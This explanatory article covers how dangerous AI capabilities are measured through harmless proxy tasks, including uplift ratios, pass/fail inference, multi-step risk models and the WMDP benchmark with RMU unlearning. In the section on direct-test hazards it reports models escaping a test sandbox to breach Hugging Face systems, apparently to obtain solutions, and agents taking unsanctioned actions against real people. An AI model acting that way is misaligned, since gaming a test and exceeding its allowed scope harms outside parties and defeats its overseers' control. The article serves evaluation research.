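# Benign proxy tasks for measuring dangerous AI capabilities

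## Why dangerous abilities are tested with harmless tasks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that operate without human control. Most of them don't involve the dangerous act itself. Instead, an evaluator might ask the model about related science or have it try to break into a practice network, then use the result to estimate how well it would do the dangerous task. The harmless task is called a proxy task, and it stands for the target task, the dangerous one that nobody should carry out as a test.

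In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill does not always meet that definition. A model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges, so its explanation may help a novice very little but help a state that already has the industrial plant a good deal. An evaluation therefore has to specify whose ability it is measuring as well as the task.

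The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) run these evaluations, generally before release. Governments run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing models for two years when the UK government published its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Research groups such as RAND and SecureBio also publish biological evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators outside the developer tend to get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time.

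### From a score to a decision

Companies connect test results to action through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. The nonprofit evaluator METR found such thresholds in nine developers' policies when it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2025.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, Anthropic plans to maintain automated filters on dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from the filters, and security measures around the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not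 release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

These thresholds describe events in the world, but an evaluation produces a score on a task, so evaluators have to link the two. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common approach in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, with three stages that overlap in practice. Evaluators first compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, they can often stop there. If not, they look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that experts think an attacker must have and usually lacks, and test whether the model supplies it. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they simulate a large part of the threat and compare people who have the model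 with people who don't.

Much of this reasoning aims to rule out dangerous abilities. Failing a rule-out test is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, while passing a rule-in test is good evidence that the model has it. If novices using a model still perform far below experts on a necessary technical task, developers may conclude that the task remains a bottleneck. Good performance on the same task is harder to interpret, because the task may be necessary for the harm but far from sufficient.

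OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or that can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Testing for these abilities directly would mean attacking systems that people depend on. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from preliminary evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had reached the threshold, and its policy did not require it to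 do so before acting.

Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot say in much detail in advance which evaluations will settle the question. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the wording of OpenAI's biological threshold doesn't make clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The biosecurity group SecureBio doubts that there is a line to find, and in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* it expects risky biological ability to emerge along a spectrum.

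### What a direct test can leave behind

If an evaluator tested a model on the dangerous task itself instead of a proxy, the test could produce hazardous text, because a correct answer to a question about making a weapon is an instruction for making one. If the evaluator removed the model's refusals or trained it further in the hazardous field, the test could also leave a more dangerous set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It could even produce hazardous materials or a real attack, if somebody followed the model's advice in a laboratory or the model's code reached a stranger's computer.

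*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) described most of these hazards early. It counts test questions and published results as hazardous text, along with the model's answers. Test questions with good answers can be used to train another model in the same ability, and a weapons programme can learn from a published result that something is possible. The paper also raises concerns about methods, because a clever way of drawing a dangerous ability out of one model may work on similar models controlled by people who would misuse it. For this reason, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) regards such methods as potentially too sensitive to share, even where it favours cooperation on testing.

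Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between applying an off-the-shelf training method to an existing model and inventing a new way to make a model dangerous. They compare the second to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study it, and suggest that such work may need very high security. The comparison seems especially fair in one respect, because model weights can be copied and so a theft cannot be undone.

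Real attacks were the more speculative hazard in 2023, but they no longer are. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get the test's solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and that on-call staff had decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

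The same summer, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own routine evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were disabled. They took 19 separate actions across 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported.

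In both cases the organisation had assigned a proxy task and had not set out to attack a real target. The harm came from models that went outside the exercise. A proxy task is harmless only while the model stays within its limits, and stronger models are harder to contain. OpenAI similarly acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of testing models internally grow with their abilities, and reported that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its systems.

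### Getting a model to show its full ability

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the evaluator failed to bring it out. Elicitation, the effort to make a model show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training, can change results a great deal. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance. More recently, AISI found that the usual caps on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test affect both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

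Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines every question scores the same as one that knows nothing. Some attackers can get around refusals by tricking the model into answering or by retraining it. To estimate the worst case, evaluators therefore also test a full-strength variant, a version of the model that does not refuse and has often been trained further in the hazardous field. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers keeping such versions for assessment only. Some developers have gone as far as malicious fine-tuning, training a model for harm as a determined attacker might.

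Testing a dangerous ability accurately conflicts with testing it safely. The closer evaluators come to the worst case, the more dangerous the thing they have on their own servers. If they hold back, their result will be too low. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

### Uplift

A model's own score only partly measures the risk of misuse by people, because a would-be attacker already has search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. Evaluators therefore also measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI than with the internet and other ordinary tools alone. They give two similar groups the same task but let only one group use the model.

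Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio for the result:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

In a hypothetical trial, 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory exercise, half of them with AI. If 25 of the 100 with AI complete it, compared with 10 of the 100 without, the group with AI succeeds two and a half times as often, and U = 25/10 = 2.5. A value of 1 would mean that the model made no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that people did worse with it. The published ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected range from 0.94, for teams planning a biological attack on paper, to 2.5, for people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

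If nobody in the group without AI succeeds, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues write the ratio as infinity and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that people can now do a task they could not do at all without AI. They want this flag to trigger the closest scrutiny. The idea is sensible, but in small trials chance can easily trigger the flag. With ten people in each group, one lucky success among those with AI gives the same infinite ratio as ten successes. If both groups score zero, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, and the task was probably too hard for the trial to reveal anything about uplift.

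Even a finite ratio needs to appear with the raw success rates, because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give U = 2. The unaided success rate also limits how high U can go. If 60% of people succeed unaided, U cannot exceed about 1.7, however good the model is.

Some studies report odds instead, and the two are easy to confuse. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have succeeded, giving a U of about 3.4. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would give a U of only about 1.6.

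### The kinds of proxy

Uplift can be measured on almost any task people perform, so the choice of task matters a great deal. Evaluators use six broad kinds of proxy task, and some studies combine them.

| Kind of proxy | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows facts close to a hazardous subject | Whether anyone could act on those facts |
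| Expert troubleshooting tests | Whether the model can work out why a procedure failed, compared with specialists | Manual skill, equipment, and the rest of the project |
| Harmless hands-on work | Whether people with the model complete real laboratory tasks using safe materials | Getting dangerous materials, avoiding detection, and whatever is peculiar to the hazardous agent |
| Practice targets | Whether the model can break into systems set up for the exercise | Much of the disorder of a working network, and often its defenders |
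| Smaller models | How an ability changes with scale, at lower cost and risk | Abilities that appear only in larger models |
| Tests stopped early | Whether the model reaches a chosen level | How far past that level it could go |

Knowledge questions are the cheapest of these proxies. The WMDP benchmark, a multiple-choice test of knowledge adjacent to weapons and hacking, needs no laboratory and can be marked by a computer. Hands-on trials are slow and expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could run one for every model. Early stopping is a rule for ending a test, so evaluators can add it to other proxies. They may also stop a test for reasons unrelated to danger. The tool in AISI's *Optimal stopping* ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which saves computing but does not by itself prevent a model from reaching a hazardous result.

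A proxy task can overestimate or underestimate a dangerous ability because of what it leaves out. A practice network without defenders makes an attack look easier than it would be. A laboratory trial does the same when the organisers provide the bench, the materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. A quiz may make a model look weaker than it is if the model takes it without tools or much time to reason.

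The choice of proxy can also change the finding. The 4.7-fold figure came from a test of writing protocols. In a trial of mid-2025 models, 153 people did the work in a laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed the full sequence of tasks.

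## When a harmless task can predict a dangerous one

Those two results can both be right, because a laboratory project needs both a workable protocol and someone to carry it out. Most proxy tasks test skills that are necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous task, so a model's failure is usually more informative than its success.

### Why failing tells more than passing

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues show how a developer could build a rule-out argument from harmless tasks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. In their example, a person with no technical training uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer chooses hacking exercises as proxies and measures how well people of different skill levels do on them with only internet search. If the untrained person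 with the model still scores below a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level up, the developer concludes that the scenario is of no concern. Goemans and colleagues call a proxy adequate if failing it would justify that conclusion, whether or not passing it would prove anything.

They also suggest testing the easiest harmful scenarios first, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in other scenarios. This makes easy tests useful for arguing that a model does not pose a serious risk.

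*Safety Cases* (2024) holds that developers can easily provide evidence of a dangerous ability by showing that a system passes an array of proxy tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) is more cautious. It holds that a pass sets a lower bound on what the system can do, and that applying this result to the real world assumes the proxy is a good one. The cautious view seems right for most current proxies. For example, one proxy in *Safety Cases* is answering basic questions about weapons development, which a model could do well while being little help to anyone working in a laboratory.

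A model's failure on a proxy task can also mislead. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks their model does badly on, and they suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

How much a proxy result should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often hazardous and harmless models pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are hazardous, meaning they could really help someone carry out the target task. If 95% of the hazardous models and 40% of the harmless ones pass the proxy, then 95 hazardous and 360 harmless models pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is hazardous from 10% to about 21% (95/455). Only 5 of the 545 models that fail are hazardous, so a fail lowers the probability to about 1%.

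Bayes' rule gives the same answer by multiplying the starting odds by a likelihood ratio. A hazardous model is about 2.4 times (0.95/0.40) as likely to pass as a harmless one, so a pass is fairly weak evidence that a model is hazardous. A harmless model is 12 times (0.60/0.05) as likely to fail as a hazardous one.

These pass rates are invented. Nobody knows the rate for hazardous models, because nobody has a collection of models with confirmed ability at the target task. But varying the numbers helps show what makes a test better or worse.

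| Hypothetical case | Models that are hazardous | Hazardous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of hazard after a pass | Probability of hazard after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 10% | 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Easy test, poor elicitation | 10% | 60% | 25% | 21% | 5.6% |
| Easy test, stronger generation of models | 50% | 95% | 40% | 70% | 7.7% |
| Saturated test | 10% | 99% | 95% | 10% | 2.2% |
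| Hard test | 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |

In this example, poor elicitation doesn't change what a pass means, but it makes the remaining probability of hazard after a fail six times as high. The starting probability also matters, so a test that reassured people about an older generation of models may not reassure them about a newer one, even if the questions and the pass rates stay the same.

Passing the hard test is good evidence that a model is hazardous, because almost no harmless model passes it, but failing is poor evidence that a model is safe, because half of the hazardous models also fail. An evaluator who wants to be able to reach either conclusion will probably need both an easy test and a hard one.

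### A target made of many steps

A dangerous project usually consists of many steps, and evaluators can often test only some of them. In the simplest model, every step is necessary, the attacker gets one try at each, and the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the project is then the product of the chances for the steps:

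P(whole project) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of success at each of five steps, and AI raises this to 56%. Success at each step is only 1.4 times as likely, but the chance of completing all five rises from about 1.0% (0.40⁵) to about 5.5% (0.56⁵), which is 5.4 times as high. A trial of a single step could easily miss the gain. It would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 56%, and several published uplift trials had 25 or fewer.

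The project may also have a sixth step that nobody tested, such as getting hold of a controlled material. If the novice succeeds at that step one time in 1,000, with or without AI, then AI raises the chance of completing the whole project from about 1 in 98,000 to about 1 in 18,000. The uplift is still 5.4, but the absolute chance remains tiny. CSIS argues that the resources an attacker still lacks matter as much as the ones AI supplies. If a later model raised success at the sixth step to one in ten, the chance of completing the project would rise to about 1 in 180. A developer who relies on an untested bottleneck therefore has to keep checking that it is still there.

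Real attackers can usually try again, and their chances then depend on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose the novice in the five-step example has 20 tries, each at a single step. If every failure sends the novice back to the start, AI raises the chance of finishing from about 10% to 38%. If the novice keeps the steps already completed, the chance is about 95% without AI and 99.9% with it. AI adds only about 5 percentage points in the second case, although the danger is far greater.

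*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that fail every test. It reanalyses a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues started an early Gemini model from a prepared state at each of four steps. The model failed all ten runs at every step. Under the paper's assumptions, those 40 failures support 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a limited number of attempts at individual steps. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress, and an agent left running overnight could make many more than 10.

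The calculation also assumes that the agent does no better from states it reaches by itself than from prepared ones, and tests that start from prepared states cannot confirm this.

The steps of a real project are also unlikely to be independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a quarter, but the true chance that both succeed is one half if they always succeed together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. A skilled and patient attacker probably does better than average at every step, so multiplying average success rates tends to underestimate the danger. In the extreme case, the same 40% of novices would succeed at all five steps. The chance of completing the project without AI would then be 40% instead of 1%, and AI would raise it to 56%, an uplift of 1.4 instead of 5.4.

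The list of steps can also be wrong, because agents may succeed without following it. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) estimated agents' success rates on ten harmless tasks, drawn mainly from a benchmark for general AI assistants, by multiplying their success rates on the individual steps. They ran agents 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each step. When they counted only runs that completed every step in order as successes, the estimate agreed with the true success rate on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that ended in the right answer, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. They attribute this to successful runs that did not follow the prescribed steps.

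This result is a serious problem for rule-out tests in particular, because a skill that seems necessary may be needed only on the route the test designers had in mind.

One way to avoid assuming that steps are independent is to estimate each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Its estimates also depend on the hardest task the AI can solve on a hacking benchmark. The paper multiplies these probabilities together, then by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage from a successful attack.

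The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are largely judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one ransomware scenario, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for tricking people into giving access, so they used the hacking scores for that step too. When they replaced the experts with ones simulated by a language model, the estimated increase in total risk was lower, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

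### Measuring how alike two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues want to base the choice of proxy more on measurement. Their framework rates each task numerically on features such as its complexity, the expertise it needs, the fields it draws on and how easily others could detect it. Their example uses 18 features. A formula then uses the ratings for two tasks to calculate a similarity score.

Researchers would first check how well results on a proxy predict results on nearby tasks in this space. They would extend the finding to less similar targets only if the prediction was good enough, for example if it accounted for more than 25% of the variation in outcomes on cases not used to fit it (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25).

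An R² of 0.25 is a low threshold because it leaves 75% of the variance unexplained, which means √0.75, or about 87%, of the original standard deviation remains. Suppose uplift averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Knowing the proxy result would reduce the typical error only from 1 to 0.87, which would hardly help a developer decide whether the true uplift was 1.5 or 3. The appendix recommends an even lower minimum, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and leaves 97% of the standard deviation.

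The larger problem is that the validation procedure in the appendix requires researchers to measure uplift on both the proxy and the target, and a stricter cutoff would not solve this. If researchers could safely measure uplift on the target, they would not need the proxy. They can validate proxies against other harmless tasks, or perhaps mildly sensitive ones, but nobody can test by experiment whether the results extrapolate to the target.

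The worked example in the appendix compares designing a harmless protein with planning how to acquire sensitive biological materials. It gives the two tasks a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues state that they assumed the coefficients used to calculate the 88%. With those coefficients, even a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% probability of being valid.

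The similarity formula also needs work, because it can rate a task as more similar to a different task than to itself. With two equally weighted features, a task rated (1, 0.5) scores 1.11 against itself and 1.33 against a task rated (1, 0). Still, published ratings would improve on intuition, because other experts could see and dispute them.

Developers also release models faster than researchers can run human trials. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

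U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier trials. A developer could use the forecast for minor new versions and run human trials only for spot checks and when a model's forecast crosses a set level.

The idea is a reasonable way to decide which models need a trial, but the data are too limited for it at present. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from five studies that did not all use the same task. With so few points, a regression on three or four benchmarks could fit the existing data closely and still predict badly. A regression also cannot include infinite ratios, so it would omit the cases that Vaccaro and colleagues consider most alarming.

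### When training breaks the link

A regression fitted to ordinary models may not predict accurately for models trained differently. Across ordinary models, scores on many tests rise together, mostly because larger and better-trained models are better at almost everything. A biology quiz can therefore predict the quality of a model's laboratory advice even if the two draw on different skills. If a developer then trains a model on the quiz, its score can rise without its advice improving.

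Training against a proxy can mislead in the other direction, by making a model look safer than it is. If developers use the WMDP questions to choose what a model should unlearn, for example, a lower WMDP score afterwards does not by itself show that the model has lost the wider ability. In a call for research proposals open in early 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy listed two related questions as unsolved: whether a change in score from fine-tuning carries over to other tests, and how easily someone could lower a dangerous-capability score in a way that is hard to detect.

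Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as death. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that requires more than a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve their prediction of the outcome.

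The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about relying on proxies. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The trial gave either the drugs or a placebo to patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. For AI, training corresponds to the drug and the proxy score to the irregular heartbeats, but evaluators cannot safely observe the outcome.

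### Raising the bar after each pass

When models pass a dangerous-capability test, evaluators often write a harder one. Critics complain that this lets developers treat a fail as evidence of safety and a pass as a sign that the test was too easy, so no result ever counts as evidence of danger.

Defenders of harder tests reply that passing an easy test proves little, and the numbers above support them, since a model that passes the easy test still has a 79% chance of being harmless. Evaluators also have to replace questions that most strong models can answer. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer usefully distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

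The critics' complaint is strongest when a developer has only easy tests and its model has passed them all. According to *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, easier tests are fine as long as the developer is running the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. That is hard to do because large human trials can take months, and a model may cross the threshold in the meantime.

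Open Philanthropy therefore offered to fund rule-in tests in advance. It wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and probably take them days or more. The tests were to include the hardest steps on a plausible route to catastrophe, and a model would have to identify and connect the steps itself. The nearest equivalent in biology would be a trial in which novices complete a harmless project from start to finish, including finding the protocol and buying the equipment. Such a trial would be far more convincing than a quiz, but it would also reintroduce more of the original hazard the more closely it resembled the target task.

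Developers can partly answer the complaint without a perfect test by deciding beforehand what they will do after a pass. A 21% probability may be enough to justify safeguards, even though it is far from proof. Safeguards that would prevent the harm are worth having if the harm would cost more than about five times as much as they do. OpenAI reasoned similarly with Astra when it tightened security because it could not rule out the Critical threshold. Rule-in tests matter more for very costly responses, such as halting development, because a 21% probability may not persuade a company or a government to accept them.

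## Multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is one of the most widely used tests of dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a test that any researcher could run, because most existing tests were private and covered a few narrow scenarios. It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 a question.

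In the standard setup for multiple-choice questions, software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it gets a score even if it would refuse the same question in conversation.

### Writing questions that are safe to publish

Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might proceed and where an AI could help. The biology threat model runs from planning an attack through design, construction and testing to release. The cybersecurity threat model runs from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it. More than half of the cybersecurity questions concern finding flaws and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues think is often the hardest stage. Only 20 concern gathering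 information. The chemistry questions cover obtaining materials, making and purifying a substance, transporting it and using it.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Li and colleagues immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, where experts had the most concerns, two more specialists judged whether each question revealed sensitive information. Outside lawyers then helped assess the whole set against US export controls, which restrict the transfer of weapons technology and of some civilian technology with military uses. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that coordinated the project. The earliest published scores may therefore not be strictly comparable with later ones.

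WMDP sorts knowledge into three levels. Green knowledge is general and worth keeping, such as basic cell biology. Red knowledge would directly help someone cause serious harm, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Yellow knowledge lies in between, and WMDP's questions test only this level.

A yellow question can be related to red knowledge in three ways:

- **Precursor:** the question covers something a person would learn on the way to the red knowledge. For example, published research on enhancing pathogens is a precursor to designing new ones.
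- **Neighbour:** the question comes from the same topic but is less dangerous. Questions about making chemicals range from harmless to very hazardous, so the writers chose some close to the boundary.
- **Component:** the question covers one part of a dangerous whole. A cyberweapon has several parts, and the writers asked about parts that are mainly useful for attack.

These relationships support different conclusions. A model lacks something essential if it doesn't know a component that every version of a weapon needs. But a model that doesn't know a neighbouring fact may still know the dangerous one, and its wrong answer is informative only to the extent that models tend to learn both together. WMDP groups its questions by subject, so a user can't tell from a low score which kind of question the model got wrong.

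The need to publish the questions safely also limits what they can measure. Li and colleagues left out additional questions about the release of pandemic agents, and they say that some of the biology topics they included consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. This is a good reason to think the questions on those topics are safe, but a model that can answer them gives an attacker little more than a search engine would. Questions that are safe to publish will therefore often measure uplift poorly.

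Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, so by their account the benchmark is a test for ruling out dangerous capability. They state that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to create a weapon.

The reason they gave has weakened since 2024, because newer models reason much better. Their conclusion still holds, but now mostly because a quiz can't test whether anyone could obtain the materials or do the laboratory work. They expected critics to say that these practical obstacles matter more than knowledge, and replied that automation and outsourcing may lower the obstacles and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. This is a good argument for measuring knowledge, but it doesn't make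 a high score easier to interpret.

### Unlearning and the 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues also built WMDP to measure unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Their own method, RMU, works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it reads a text. During further training, RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large random vector, which makes them hard for later layers to use. It also penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text. In simplified form, the training minimises

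loss = (distance from the random vector, on hazardous text)² + α × (distance from the original activations, on ordinary text)²

where a larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge. For biology, the hazardous text consisted of scientific papers that the writers had used for the WMDP questions, but not the questions themselves. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including virology, to check what else the models lost. They tested three models that anyone can download.

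| Model | WMDP-Bio, before and after | All of MMLU, before and after | MMLU virology, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% |

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, lost most of its measured WMDP knowledge and only one point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, its score on ordinary virology fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, and its score on ordinary computer security fell from 65% to 45%. RMU had removed a good deal of harmless knowledge along with the knowledge it targeted. The loss barely changed the MMLU average because MMLU covers many unrelated subjects. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit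 would justify the damage to general ability.

*The WMDP Benchmark* also used unlearning to test whether WMDP tracks more dangerous knowledge than its public questions cover. The paper compared Zephyr's accuracy on the public biology questions with its accuracy on 122 others that were withheld because they contained sensitive information. The two accuracies were similar both before and after unlearning with RMU. The paper concludes that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous biology knowledge.

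The test gives good evidence for one narrow claim. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on 122 questions is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/122)

which is about 8 points either way for accuracies like Zephyr's. Unlearning lowered accuracy by roughly 30 points, which is far too much to be chance. For this model, then, unlearning that worked on the public questions also worked on more sensitive ones.

This is much weaker evidence that WMDP can be used to compare models. An error of 8 points is slightly larger than the gap on WMDP-Bio between Mixtral and GPT-4, which scored 82.2%. Li and colleagues also tested only one model in two states, and in the second state it was close to guessing. Guessing gives a score of about 25% on any four-choice test, so the model's scores in that state were almost guaranteed to agree. The remaining evidence is that one ordinary model scored about the same on both sets.

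The private questions also came from the same project and had the same format as the public ones, so they may share any weaknesses of the public set. Li and colleagues write that the experiment shows that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but it measured only answers to quiz questions. At best, it could link yellow knowledge to red knowledge. Linking red knowledge to a working weapon would require separate evidence.

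A better version of this test would take little work, since the questions already exist. Li and colleagues could give both sets to 20 or 30 ordinary models from different developers and see whether the scores rise together. This would also help detect models that have memorised WMDP, which has been public since March 2024, because they should do noticeably better on the public questions than on the private ones. Chemistry and cybersecurity would need new private sets, as the original test covered only biology.

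### Answering without the question

A model can sometimes find the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the way the choices are written. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving three language models the answer choices from WMDP-Bio without the questions. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice what chance would give. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this, because the highest-scoring model's training data reportedly included nothing from after December 2023, before WMDP came out.

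All three models answered 405 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the biology set. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so they were probably using many of the same clues. One clue is answer length, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

Cues such as answer length undermine the usual correction for guessing, which assumes that a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, someone who always picks the longest answer would know 28% of the hazardous biology answers, even though this strategy requires no knowledge of biology.

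At least some of the 405 questions still test knowledge. If three of the choices are false statements about viruses, a model that knows virology can pick out the true one without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. They trained an ordinary model that scored 73% on these questions, while two otherwise similar models trained without text on hazardous biology scored 49% and 57%. Filtering the training text should not have made so much difference if wording alone gave the answers away. The 31.8% is therefore better read as the share of questions open to shortcuts than as the share that requires no knowledge.

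O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected sets. The first removes the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second turns WMDP-Bio into a fill-in test, in which the model never sees the choices side by side. For each possible answer, the evaluator calculates how probable the model finds that wording after the question:

score = (1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(word n)]

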